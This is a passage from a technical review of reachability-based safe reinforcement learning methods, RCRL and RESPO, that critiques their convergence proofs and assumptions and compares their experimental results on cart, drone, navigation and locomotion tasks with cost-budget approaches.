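R_max is the largest reward per step and T is the length of an episode. H_Δ is the smallest non-zero difference between two costs, and P_min is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching a state in the sampled trajectories. With rewards of at most 1, binary costs, γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step episodes, the bound is about 2.3 million even if P_min is 1. The bound covers the worst case, in which a tiny late reduction in cost is weighed against the largest possible gain in return. A much smaller multiplier may be enough in practice.

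### Several constraints

RESPO can also prioritize some constraints over others. In Ganai and colleagues' example, two drones must pass through a tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls comes first, keeping the drones at least 0.5 metres apart comes second, and keeping them within 0.8 metres of each other for communication is a soft constraint with its own cost limit.

The algorithm learns a separate REF for each of the two hard constraints. It multiplies the reward and the other two constraints by 1 − p₁(s), where p₁ is the estimated probability of hitting a wall. When a collision is almost certain, nearly all the weight is on reducing wall violations. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the REF for the minimum distance to weight the reward and the soft constraint in the same way. The drones can therefore briefly break the distance limits when that is the only way to avoid a wall.

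## What the convergence proofs show

Yu et al. and Ganai et al. each prove that the policy their algorithm trains almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random samples drawn during training. A policy is locally optimal if no small change to its weights improves the objective while still satisfying the constraints, so it can be much worse than the best policy.

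Both proofs adapt a template from *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* by Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), which limits the average cost over the worst runs, where the worst runs are a chosen fraction of all runs. That problem has one constraint and one multiplier, whereas RCRL and RESPO constrain many starting states separately, which makes several steps of the template harder to justify. No correction to either theorem appears to have been published, so the criticisms here are a reading of the proofs, not established results.

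### Fast and slow updates

Training changes the critics, the policy and the multipliers at the same time, and each depends on the others. The theory of multi-time-scale stochastic approximation makes it possible to analyse them one at a time. Chow and colleagues explain it with two quantities:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + aₖ(f(xₖ, yₖ) + noise)

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + bₖ(g(xₖ, yₖ) + noise)

Both step sizes shrink towards zero, but bₖ shrinks faster, so bₖ/aₖ also goes to zero and y eventually hardly moves compared with x. The fast quantity x then behaves as if y were constant and settles at some value μ(y), while the slow quantity y behaves as if x had already settled, so it follows g(μ(y), y).

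In the earlier driving example, the return is 6u − u², the cost is u and the budget is 2. The policy changes faster than the multiplier λ. For a fixed λ, u changes at the rate 6 − 2u − λ and settles at u = 3 − λ/2. The multiplier then changes at the rate u − 2 = 1 − λ/2 and settles at λ = 2, which gives u = 2.

Each sequence of step sizes must also have an infinite sum, so that the updates can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise eventually dies out. The sequences 1/k^0.6, 1/k^0.8 and 1/k meet all the conditions for three time scales, but they separate slowly. After a million updates, each step size is only about 16 times the next.

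The theory also requires μ to be Lipschitz, meaning its output changes at most in proportion to its input. The driving example meets this condition, since raising λ by 1 lowers u by 0.5. In the earlier example with only a fast and a slow action, the policy jumps from one to the other at λ ≈ 13.3, so the condition fails. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) explicitly assumes that each multiplier value leads to a unique settled policy that varies continuously with the multiplier. The RCRL and RESPO proofs rely on a similar property but do not list it among their assumptions.

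### RCRL's three time scales

The critics learn fastest, so the proof treats the policy and multipliers as fixed while the critics converge. Both critic updates are contractions, so each critic converges to a unique solution. The safety critic converges to the discounted value V_γ, but the proof treats this solution as the true safety value V_h. The theorem therefore applies at best to the constraint V_γ(s) ≤ 0, which a policy can satisfy even when it leads to a violation that is small or far in the future.

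The policy learns on the middle time scale. The proof treats the multipliers as fixed and the critics as settled, so the actor's update is noisy gradient descent on the Lagrangian. The difference between the Lagrangian and its value at a local minimum serves as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that cannot increase during the descent. A policy that starts close enough to the minimum therefore approaches it. The cap λ_max helps keep the noise bounded.

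The multiplier network learns slowest. Let θ be the policy's weights and ξ the multiplier network's weights. For each ξ, the policy's weights converge to θ*(ξ), and ξ moves in the direction that increases L(θ*(ξ), ξ) until it reaches a local maximum ξ*. According to the proof, θ*(ξ*) and ξ* form a local saddle point. A standard theorem then implies that the policy is locally optimal.

The downhill argument requires the actor's update to follow the gradient of the Lagrangian. The surrogate Lagrangian multiplies V_h at a starting state s₀ by λ(s₀), so λ(s₀) should determine how much safety counts in later actions. The update instead uses the multiplier at the state where the policy acts. It also gives weight to safety after the worst moment of a run, when actions can no longer affect V_h(s₀). Applying the constraint at every visited state may be good for safety, but the updates no longer have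 to lower the Lagrangian. For ordinary returns, the policy gradient theorem guarantees that such local updates, averaged over the visited states with the right weights, give the gradient of the return from the starting state, but the theorem does not cover a constraint whose weight changes from state to state.

The proof also requires a gradient that changes gradually, but the maximum in V_h can make it jump. Suppose that a weight θ shifts a cart's path so that the cart overshoots the right-hand limit by 0.1 + θ and the left-hand limit by 0.1 − θ. For small θ, V_h is then 0.1 + |θ|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at θ = 0. The proof cites Chow and colleagues for the gradual change, but their policies are random, with action probabilities that vary smoothly with the weights, whereas RCRL's proof concerns a deterministic policy.

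### RESPO's four time scales

RESPO places the reachability estimation function (REF) between the policy and the multiplier:

| Time scale | RCRL | RESPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Reward and safety critics | Reward and cost critics |
| Second | Policy | Policy |
| Third | Multiplier network | REF |
| Fourth | – | Single multiplier |

The critic and policy steps resemble RCRL's, and the policy step has a similar weighting problem. The Lagrangian weights the return and cost from a starting state by that state's estimated risk p(s₀), but the policy update uses the current state's risk.

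Ganai and colleagues show that the REF update is a contraction when the policy is fixed, so the estimate p(s) would converge to that policy's discounted risk. But the policy learns faster than the REF, so it adapts every time p changes. The proof does not show that the policy and the REF converge together.

Suppose a fast action gives a return of 10 but always causes a violation with a cost of 1, while a slow action gives a return of 6 and no violation. If λ is fixed at 2 and we ignore discounting, RESPO's loss is −8 + 9p for the fast action and −6 + 6p for the slow one. The fast action has the lower loss when p is below 2/3, but choosing it pushes p towards 1. Above 2/3, the slow action has the lower loss, and choosing it pushes p towards 0. The estimate p therefore hovers around 2/3 while the policy keeps switching between the two actions.

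For λ above 4, the slow action has the lower loss at every p, so the policy becomes safe and p falls to zero. Violations during the switching raise λ, so actual training would probably escape the cycle. But the proof requires the REF to converge for each fixed λ that training passes through.

The REF also has to match φ*(s), the risk under a safest policy, but it can only learn the risk under the current policy. Ganai and colleagues argue that the policy training converges to is at least as safe as one trained with a weight of λ on cost, because the REF only adds to that weight. As λ grows without limit, the policy approaches a safest policy and its REF approaches φ*(s). If λ is capped, the REF may still reflect risks that the policy takes for reward.

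### How large RESPO's multiplier must be

RESPO's bound on λ divides the largest possible gain in return, R_max/(1 − γ), by the smallest possible reduction in cost at the end of a run, γᵀH_ΔP_min. In the earlier example, with rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000-step runs, the bound was about 2.3 million for a minimum probability P_min of 1. If P_min is 0.01, it rises to about 230 million. Most of the bound's size comes from discounting, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. With 100-step runs and P_min still at 0.01, the bound would be about 27,000.

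RESPO's training settings cannot produce a multiplier near 2.3 × 10⁸. Its learning rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and falls linearly to zero, and the Adam optimizer normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Even with one update for each of the 9 million environment steps, λ could rise by only about 225. A multiplier that large would also cause numerical problems, because standard 32-bit numbers near 2.3 × 10⁸ are spaced 16 apart, while the largest possible return in this example is 100.

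The bound also assumes that there is a smallest possible reduction in expected cost. A stochastic policy can change the probability of a violation by an arbitrarily small amount, so no such minimum exists unless the policies come from a finite set. The formula is therefore better read as a rough guide than as a guarantee.

### Assumptions and practice

Yu and colleagues acknowledge several differences between their assumptions and their experiments. The table lists these and others found by comparing the two proofs with the algorithms.

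| Subject | Assumption in the proofs | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Finite numbers of both | Continuous positions, speeds and motor commands |
| Gradients in actions | RCRL differentiates with respect to actions that it assumes to be finite in number | Continuous actions, so these gradients can exist |
| Strict feasibility | V_h ≤ 0 or V_c ≤ 0, with no margin required | No check that such a policy exists |
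| Step sizes | Infinite sums and ever-wider separation between time scales | Finite training, with separation that stays constant or narrows |
| Networks | Lipschitz gradients, with some weights confined to a bounded set | Unknown Lipschitz constants |
| Sampling | A Lagrangian averaged over starting states | Updates at states from the whole run |
| Length of runs | At most T steps | A constraint that should hold for ever |

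RESPO avoids the problem with action gradients because its policy outputs probabilities. Its update differentiates these probabilities with respect to the policy's weights, which works for a finite set of actions.

The learning rates differ most clearly from the theory. Allowing for update intervals, the critics in off-policy RCRL learn about 20 times as fast as the actor at the start of training and about 4 times as fast at the end. In on-policy RCRL, the critics and the actor share one learning rate throughout. RESPO keeps its four learning rates in a fixed ratio of 20:6:2:1. The theorems therefore do not cover these schedules. The order of the learning rates still matters in practice, though, as RESPO earned less reward when Ganai and colleagues made the REF learn too fast or too slowly.

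RCRL's proof also uses a projection that keeps the policy and multiplier weights within a bounded set. Yu and colleagues replace the projection with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step but not how far the weights can move over many steps, so it does not guarantee that the weights stay bounded.

### What a settled multiplier network enforces

When the multiplier network's weights stop changing, away from the edge of their permitted range, the average update must be zero:

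E[V_h(s)∇λ(s)] = 0

Here ∇λ(s) is the gradient of the multiplier at s with respect to the network's weights. This condition is weaker than requiring V_h(s) ≤ 0 at every state, because violations at some states can cancel margins at others.

The simplest network has only a bias term, so it gives every state the same multiplier. The gradient is then the same everywhere, and the condition reduces to E[V_h(s)] = 0. Suppose training starts equally often in states A and B, where the policy chooses a speed u and V_h = u − 2. The return is 8u − u² from A and 4u − u² from B.

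| Starting state | Speed without a constraint | Speed with a shared multiplier | Speed with separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 (violation of 1) | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 (margin of 1) | 2 |

The shared multiplier settles at 2, where the average V_h is zero. Separate multipliers would settle at 4 for A and 0 for B, and both states would satisfy the constraint. The bias-only network meets the proof's smoothness assumptions, and training converges, but the final policy is unsafe from A. The assumptions in RCRL's theorem therefore do not guarantee its conclusion.

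A slightly more flexible network can fail too. Suppose the multiplier depends on b + wx, where b and w are the only weights and x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If w settles at zero, the condition becomes E[V_h] = 0 and E[xV_h] = 0. Safety values of −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 at x = −1, 0 and 1 satisfy both equations, even though the value at x = 0 violates the constraint.

RCRL's network for the drone task has about 69,000 weights, so it can adjust the multipliers much more finely. But the condition gives only one equation per weight, and there are infinitely many states. How close the network comes to enforcing the constraint everywhere depends on how independently it can change λ at different states.

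Zhang and colleagues make a related criticism in their work on ALaM. In exact dual ascent, the update would change λ(s) in proportion to the violation at s alone. With a network, a small step of size α instead changes it by approximately

α E[V_h(s′)∇λ(s′)·∇λ(s)]

where s′ ranges over the sampled states. A violation at one state therefore changes the multiplier at every state with a similar gradient. ALaM's regression step is meant to correct this.

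### From a maximum to a saddle point

The last step of both proofs confuses two inequalities. In RCRL's notation, write θ* for θ*(ξ*). The analysis of the slowest time scale gives, for nearby ξ,

L(θ*(ξ), ξ) ≤ L(θ*, ξ*)

Here the policy adapts to every change in ξ. A saddle point requires the corresponding inequality with the policy held fixed:

L(θ*, ξ) ≤ L(θ*, ξ*)

Since θ*(ξ) minimises the Lagrangian for its own ξ, L(θ*(ξ), ξ) is at most L(θ*, ξ). An upper bound on L(θ*(ξ), ξ) is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on L(θ*, ξ), so the second inequality does not follow from the first.

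The two-action example has a maximum of the first kind at λ ≈ 13.3 but no saddle point.

The step can be repaired if the settled policy is unique and varies smoothly with the multipliers. Because the policy is already at a minimum of the Lagrangian, the shift in policy caused by a small change in λ has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian. If every state also has its own multiplier, the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers when the policy is held fixed. No permitted change in the multipliers can then raise it once the slope for each multiplier is zero, or points past the limit for a multiplier at zero or at the cap. This last part of the argument fails for RCRL because a network's output is not linear in its weights.

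Chow and colleagues define a local saddle point by comparing the policy only with nearby policies, but the multiplier with every λ ≥ 0. Comparing with every λ guarantees that the constraint holds, because if it were violated, a larger λ would always raise the Lagrangian. RCRL's proof covers only nearby network weights, and its cap on the multiplier excludes very large values, so it does not make the comparison with every λ.

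### Strict feasibility and the cap

Strict feasibility normally means that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Chow and colleagues write it with a strict inequality (<). RCRL and RESPO use the same name but write ≤, so their assumption requires only that some policy satisfies the constraints.

The difference matters because a margin helps guarantee that a finite multiplier is enough. Suppose a policy chooses u between 0 and 1, with a return of u and a cost of u² that must be zero. Only u = 0 satisfies the constraint, but for any λ above 0.5 the Lagrangian is smallest at u = 1/(2λ), which is still positive. The cost therefore keeps increasing λ. If the policy adapts immediately to each change in λ, λ grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of training time.

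RESPO's constraint can never hold with a margin, because V_c is never negative and the constraint caps it at zero. RCRL's signed constraint allows a margin at most states, but not on the boundary of S_f. For example, a cart at position 4 with speed 1 stops exactly at position 5 under full braking, so its lowest possible V_h is zero. If the starting states include all of S_f, no policy can satisfy every constraint strictly. ALaM's proof has a similar gap, because it assumes, without proving it, that an optimal multiplier exists. The example with u² meets the proof's convexity assumptions but has no optimal multiplier.

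If the multiplier reaches λ_max, Chow and colleagues double the cap and continue training. RCRL cannot use this test to decide when to stop, because the multipliers of truly infeasible states will reach any cap. A multiplier at the cap may also mean that the policy is stuck. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle on the left, there might be no small adjustment that avoids a collision, even though passing on the right would be safe. Gradient-based training can keep the robot on the left while the multiplier rises to λ_max.

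*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which uses three time scales and a single multiplier, excludes this case by assuming that every relevant local minimum satisfies the constraint. Neither RCRL nor RESPO makes this assumption. If training gets stuck in this way, the proposition that a policy satisfying RCRL's constraints has the largest feasible set does not apply.

### What survives

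Other proofs obtain firmer results by assuming more or by solving a simpler problem. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) also uses three time scales but explicitly assumes strict feasibility and a zero duality gap. It concludes that training reaches a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These require the policy to satisfy the constraints, the multipliers to obey complementary slackness and the gradient of the Lagrangian to be zero.

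*Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) and *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) study constraints on long-run average costs. There are finitely many constraints, each with its own multiplier, so these analyses need no multiplier network. Zhang and colleagues treat constraints at every state and obtain a global optimum, but only under the convexity assumptions already described. They note that the usual way to make reinforcement learning problems convex, replacing the policy with the frequencies of its states and actions, is hard to extend to this setting.

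For RCRL, a more limited guarantee still holds if there are finitely many states and each has its own multiplier between 0 and λ_max. If training converges, a multiplier strictly between these limits can stay constant only if the safety critic's value at that state is zero, and a multiplier at zero can stay there only if the value is zero or negative. Every sampled state whose multiplier ends below λ_max therefore satisfies V_γ(s) ≤ 0, provided the critic is accurate. This argument does not require convexity or a saddle point, but it does not show that training will converge or that the return will be good. A flexible multiplier network may come close to the case of separate multipliers.

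RESPO needs only one multiplier for a similar guarantee. Its update averages V_c(s)(1 − p(s)), which is never negative, so margins at some states cannot cancel violations at others. If λ converges to a value below its cap, the policy has zero cost at every sampled state where p(s) is below 1. If unavoidable risk drives λ to its cap, the policy optimises a trade-off in which cost has a fixed weight of λ_max, and convergence no longer implies that the policy satisfies the constraint.

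## What the experiments found

The convergence proofs for RCRL and RESPO do not cover the training schedules used in practice, so the evidence for both methods is mainly experimental. In 2022, Yu and colleagues tested RCRL on the cart, a simulated drone and three robot navigation tasks, and reported that it was safe after training and performed well. A year later, Ganai and colleagues tested both methods on six other tasks and found that RCRL often broke the constraint.

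### The cart

The cart is the only system in either paper with a known largest feasible set. Yu and colleagues computed S_f with a numerical Hamilton-Jacobi solver and plotted it against the states where RCRL's trained safety function is at most zero. They report that the two sets match. They also computed two sets with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead using a model of the system. Constraining the final state of each plan gave a set close to S_f, with some discretisation error, while imposing a barrier condition instead gave a smaller set.

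Yu and colleagues give no error rate for the learned set. Discounting should introduce a small error by pushing the learned boundary slightly outwards. With steps of 0.1 time units and γ = 0.99, the highest speed that counts as feasible at position 3 rises from 1.41 to about 1.49. That shift is hard to see in a plot of a 10-by-10 box, but every state between the two boundaries leads to a violation.

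It is also unclear how strongly the reward conflicted with safety in this test. The paper prints the reward as x² + v² + a², where a is the acceleration. Taken literally, this rewards the cart for moving fast and being far from the middle. Control engineers usually treat the same expression as a cost, and minimising it brings the cart to rest in the middle. A standard linear controller for that cost sets a = −x − √3v, limited to ±0.5. Even without a safety constraint, this controller brakes fully along almost the whole boundary of S_f. If Yu and colleagues meant a cost, the test shows that the safety critic can learn S_f but gives little evidence about whether the multipliers can restrain a policy that gains reward by leaving S_f.

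### A drone that follows a circle

The second test comes from safe-control-gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. A drone moving in a vertical plane has to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at altitude 1, while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The circle consists of 360 waypoints, one per time step, and the drone receives only the next one. The reward falls with the squared error in position, velocity and tilt, with position weighted most heavily.

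Two thirds of the circle lies outside the permitted altitudes, so the drone has to give up some accuracy to stay safe. Under the reward formula, a drone that followed the waypoints horizontally but stopped climbing or descending at the altitude limits would lose about 311 points per lap to position error. A drone that flew the same horizontal path at a constant altitude of 1 would lose 1,800.

Yu and colleagues compared RCRL with four other methods built on soft actor-critic (SAC), with five runs each:

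| Method | Treatment of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RCRL | V_h ≤ 0 at each state | No violations, near-optimal tracking |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Budget on expected cost, single multiplier | Higher return, many violations |
| SAC-Reward Shaping | Subtracts 0.5h from the reward | Higher return, many violations |
| SAC-CBF | Barrier condition with μ = 0.1 | No violations, large tracking error |
| SAC-SI | Safety index | Flew above the upper limit |

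The barrier baseline moved only horizontally. Its condition explains why, since at altitude 1 it allows a vertical speed of just 0.05.

Two of the other baselines had settings that made failure likely. One subtracted a penalty of 0.5h from the reward. At the top of the circle, where the waypoint is at altitude 2, the best altitude is then 1.975, counting only position error and the penalty. The coefficient would have to be raised from 0.5 to about 10 to hold the drone at 1.5. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this coefficient can take a lot of tuning.

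The safety index has a different problem because its term −(−h)² has the same value at equal distances inside and outside the limit. The index is therefore negative, which counts as safe, for a drone hovering at any altitude above about 1.82. This may be why SAC-SI settled above the upper limit. RCRL's advantage over these two baselines is weak evidence that it would beat well-tuned versions of them.

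Yu and colleagues also plotted the learned feasible sets at vertical speeds of −1, 0 and 1. RCRL's set correctly excludes states close to a limit when the drone is moving towards it. At speeds of −1 and 1, the barrier and safety-index baselines treated every altitude as unsafe. The printed formulas do not imply this, since a drone at altitude 0.8 climbing at speed 1 is moving away from the nearer limit and so satisfies both baselines' safety conditions. The baselines may therefore have excluded some states because of how they were implemented.

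Every test of the final policy started with the drone at rest in one of four positions: two at altitude 1, one at 0.53 and one at 1.47. In all four, it could stay safe by hovering. No test started with the drone moving fast towards a limit, when a state that is currently safe can still be infeasible, and none started outside S_f. The tests therefore do not show that the policy is safe throughout S_f.

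This task may also have few safe but infeasible states. *Safe Score Matching* uses a version of the same task in which the drone's maximum thrust is twice its weight. A level drone climbing at speed 1 can then stop within about 0.05, so S_f omits only a thin strip below the upper limit. If Yu and colleagues' drone had similar thrust, avoiding current violations would be nearly enough to keep it safe, unlike for the cart.

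### Navigation by sensors

The third set of tests uses Safety Gym, a widely used benchmark in which a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The robot is a point, a car or a "doggo" with 12 action variables. Some obstacles are solid pillars and others are hazard zones that the robot can enter. The policy receives only partial information about the state, through 76 sensor readings in two of the tasks and 112 in the third. These readings include lidar-style distances to nearby objects.

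For these tasks, Yu and colleagues used the on-policy version of RCRL and estimated h from the lidar distance to the nearest obstacle. RCRL had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared, and its return was similar or better. The barrier and safety-index baselines also used multiplier networks, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of constraint. Those baselines' violation rates fluctuated near zero, so RCRL had little room to be safer. Yu and colleagues do not state the number of runs, and the true feasible sets are unknown.

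In both the drone and Safety Gym tasks, RCRL violated the constraint more often early in training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to RCRL exploring up to the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside. Its safety claim applies only after training has converged, so this version is unsuitable for learning directly on a real robot that a violation could damage.

### RESPO's six benchmark tasks

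Ganai and colleagues trained each method five times on each task, for 9 million steps per run. They judged safety by accumulated cost, which increases with both the number and the size of violations. The table compares RESPO with their rerun of RCRL:

| Task and constraint | RESPO | RCRL rerun |
|---|---|---|
| PointButton: press buttons in order, avoid moving objects, hazards and wrong buttons | High reward, among the lowest costs | Slightly higher reward, over three times the cost |
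| CarGoal: drive to a goal, avoid hazards and fragile objects | Highest reward of the safe methods, moderate cost | Low reward, low cost |
| DroneCircle: fly in a circle between two boundaries | Among the highest rewards, almost no cost | Low reward, low cost |
| BallRun: roll fast within a speed limit and boundaries | Among the highest rewards, almost no cost | High reward, high cost |
| HalfCheetah: run fast without passing a line behind the start | Highest reward of the safe methods, no cost | High reward, very high cost |
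| Reacher: move an arm to a target, avoid an unsafe region | Fairly high reward, second-lowest cost | High reward, very high cost |

"Safe methods" here means every method except ordinary PPO, which ignores the constraint. Ganai and colleagues conclude that RESPO achieved the best overall balance of reward and cost. RESPO still violated the constraint at times in the two Safety Gym tasks, PointButton and CarGoal.

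Feasible Actor-Critic usually produced cautious policies in these tests. Ganai and colleagues set its cost limit to zero, and its average multiplier in the Safety Gym tasks grew to as much as nine times RESPO's single multiplier. The multipliers can never fall when the limit is zero, so these results do not show how the method performs with the positive limit that Ma and colleagues designed it for.

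RCRL's results in Ganai and colleagues' experiments contrast sharply with its low violation rates in Yu and colleagues' Safety Gym tests. The results don't clearly support randomness as an explanation, although RCRL's theory assumes a deterministic environment and policy. Ganai and colleagues added noise only to DroneCircle, by 5% at each transition, and RCRL's cost was low there. Its highest costs came from tasks without added noise. All the policies sampled their actions randomly during training, but so did the policies in Yu and colleagues' on-policy experiments.

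The settings also differed. The actor's learning rate started at six times the multiplier network's in the rerun, compared with three times in Yu and colleagues' on-policy version, so the multipliers responded more slowly relative to the policy. If Ganai and colleagues also used RESPO's non-negative h for RCRL, the safety critic had no information about safety margins and the multipliers could not fall.

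The measure also favours RESPO, which minimises accumulated cost outside S_f, while RCRL minimises only the worst violation. This difference does not explain violations that start from feasible states, where RCRL should have none. Ganai and colleagues do not separate violations by whether the starting state was feasible, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Two drones in a tunnel

In the two-drone tunnel task, both drones reached their goals under RESPO without touching the wall. They briefly came closer than the required 0.5 metres as the upper drone made way for the lower one. Later they broke the soft constraint by moving more than 0.8 metres apart, because one had to wait while the other went through.

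PPO-Lag, RCRL and Feasible Actor-Critic all collided with the wall in the same task, while RESPO avoided it. Ganai and colleagues trained the first three methods with a separate multiplier term for each constraint and no order of priority, whereas RESPO's objective gives the highest priority to avoiding the wall. The comparison therefore shows that combining reachability estimation with explicit priorities worked, but not how much each contributed. RCRL might also have avoided the wall with the same priorities. The published evidence consists of plotted trajectories, without collision rates over repeated trials.

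### Changing parts of RESPO

Ganai and colleagues also changed individual parts of RESPO to see which ones mattered. They first varied the learning rate of the reachability estimation function (REF). Raising or lowering it tenfold roughly halved the reward and generally left the cost unchanged. A hundredfold change in either direction reduced the reward to almost nothing and generally reduced the cost too.

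These results support the order of learning rates in the convergence proof. The usual rate lies between those of the policy and the multiplier, and a tenfold change moves it outside that range. Ganai and colleagues did not report results for other rates within the range, so it is unclear how precisely users have to tune this setting.

A second experiment kept the REF but replaced V_c with RCRL's V_h. Reward remained fairly high, but cost was very large. This suggests that adding a REF to RCRL is not enough to solve its problems in these tasks. Ganai and colleagues attribute the high cost to the weaker training signal from V_h and to the lack of any incentive to return to the feasible set. The experiment again measured safety by accumulated cost, which puts V_h at a disadvantage.

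The third experiment trained PPO-Lag with a cost budget of zero. This is equivalent to removing the REF from RESPO, because setting p(s) = 0 everywhere in RESPO's Lagrangian gives the same expression. Cost was low, but reward fell close to zero because the multiplier quickly became too large. The REF therefore appears to stop unavoidable violations from making the policy too cautious everywhere, as Ganai and colleagues intended.

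### A rerun in 2026

*Safe Score Matching* compares both methods with its own diffusion-based method on three flight tasks and two running and swimming tasks. Its RCRL baseline is Reachable Actor-Critic, the off-policy version.

The flight tasks include a direct check of the learned safety estimates. Each method classifies a set of starting states as safe or unsafe, and a simulated run of its own policy then shows whether each classification was right. Precision is the share of states classified as safe from which the policy stayed safe. Coverage is the share of all states that the method classified as safe. This check covers more than RCRL's four hovering starts, but a state from which one policy fails may still be feasible under another.

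On the circle-tracking task, with the same altitude limits as Yu and colleagues' test, RESPO had higher precision and coverage than the new method but tracked the circle less accurately. In a task that requires an F-16 fighter jet to settle into a low altitude band, RCRL came fairly close to the new method's success rate but classified more unsafe states as safe. A method that constrains only expected cost made the most errors of this kind in all three flight tasks, which supports using reachability.

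In the other two tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps above the limit in an episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs:

| Task | Measure | RCRL, 1 million steps | RESPO, 1 million steps | RESPO, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Reward | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 447 ± 142 | 2,323 ± 323 |
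| HalfCheetah | Cost | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 3.9 |
| Swimmer | Reward | 75 ± 57 | 13 ± 12 | 37 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | Cost | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 12.2 ± 4.6 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |

RESPO gave consistent results but learned slowly. Even after 10 million training steps, it broke the speed limit on just under 1% of steps in both tasks, although its constraint required zero cost.

RCRL's average number of violations on HalfCheetah combines two very different outcomes. In two of the five runs, the multiplier fell to about zero and the policy then broke the limit at almost every step. The reported mean and standard deviation are consistent with about 979 violations in each of those runs and almost none in the other three.

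After 250,000, 500,000 and 750,000 steps, the mean cost was about 196 with a standard deviation of about 438, which fits a single failing run. At least one run therefore failed late in training, going from almost no violations at 750,000 steps to violating the constraint nearly all the time by 1 million.

RCRL should correct such a failure, because a positive V_h raises the multiplier. One possible reason it did not is the softplus function at the end of the multiplier network. When the multiplier is close to zero, so is the function's slope, and a violation produces only a small gradient. The Adam optimizer partly compensates by rescaling small gradients. RCRL's mean reward on Swimmer was also unsteady, going from 48 to 68 to 41 to 75 at successive quarters of training. These swings resemble the oscillation that Zhang and colleagues designed ALaM to reduce, but *Safe Score Matching* does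 not test whether they have the same cause.

This rerun also differed from the original, because *Safe Score Matching* used settings tuned for 1 million training steps, while RCRL's published settings suit runs of 3 million. Longer training or different settings might prevent the failures. Still, the results agree with Ganai and colleagues' finding that RCRL sometimes combines high reward with very high cost. In this rerun, the violations occurred without added noise and with RCRL's own off-policy algorithm.

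## Comparison with cost budgets

RCRL replaces the cost budget with a constraint at each state, but budgets are still more common. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) report in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms in the main software libraries limit cumulative cost. The two formulations are equivalent in one special case and differ mainly in what counts as harm.

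### What an average leaves out

Suppose that training draws from 1,000 equally likely starting states and that the budget is 1. All three of these policies meet it exactly:

| Cost from each start | Average cost | Starts with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| 990 starts at 0, 10 at 100 | 1 | 990 |
| 900 starts at 0, 100 at 10 | 1 | 900 |
| 1,000 starts at 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each unsafe step costs 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible discounted cost is 100. The policy in the first row therefore violates the constraint at every step from ten of its starting states. If all the starting states are feasible, all three policies violate a reachability constraint.

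The budget limits how common severe cases can be, since at most 1% of starts can have a cost of 100. Lowering the budget to 0.1 would still allow one such start in a thousand.

Discounting allows a similar trade-off over time. A policy that stays safe for 459 steps and then violates the constraint forever has a discounted cost of 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.99, so it meets the budget of 1 even if it does this from every starting state.

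### A budget of zero

A budget of zero removes these trade-offs. Costs are never negative, so the average of V_c(s) over starting states is zero only if V_c(s) = 0 with probability 1 under d₀. As in RESPO, V_c(s) = 0 means that the policy stays safe for ever from s.

In a deterministic environment, V_c(s) = 0 exactly when V_h(s) ≤ 0. If every starting state is feasible, a zero budget and RCRL's constraint therefore allow the same policies, except for policies that fail only at starting states with zero probability. The training signal still differs, since V_c reflects every violation but gives no safety margin.

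The other difference is that the zero-budget problem has no solution when some starts are infeasible. This is the case for a cart that starts uniformly in its safe box, since 58% of its starts are infeasible.

Raising the budget to cover unavoidable costs works only if the designer knows them exactly. Suppose 580 of 1,000 starts are infeasible and the safest policy incurs a cost of 40 from each, so the lowest possible average is 23.2. A budget of 23.2 forces the policy to be as safe as possible from every start. A budget of 24.2 allows an additional total cost of 1,000, which is enough for the policy to violate the constraint permanently from ten feasible starts. RCRL and RESPO avoid this by treating feasible and infeasible states differently.

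### Budgets that limit the chance of a violation

A small positive budget can also limit how often violations occur. The probability of a violation in a run is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, because every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step. If the expected number is at most 0.01, at least 99% of runs have no violations.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) extends this argument to discounted costs. Discounting weakens the guarantee because violations late in an episode add little to the total. For a 500-step episode with a nominal 1% limit, the paper's formula gives a guarantee of about 1.3% at γ = 0.999 and 30% at γ = 0.99. A stricter budget can restore the original limit.

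A budget on expected unsafe steps also limits the probability of a violation, but a policy can meet that probability limit and still exceed the budget. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of a violation that lasts 50 steps has 0.5 expected unsafe steps, so it exceeds a budget of 0.01 even though it meets the 1% limit. Where violations tend to last, the budget makes the policy more cautious than the probability limit requires.

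Mestres and colleagues still trained with a cumulative cost, because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning. Their method keeps each policy update close to the direction that improves reward while controlling the cost. In simulation, a humanoid robot learned to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres. It was safer than one trained with PPO-Lag and performed about as well. The trained policies also worked on a real humanoid and a small drone without further training.

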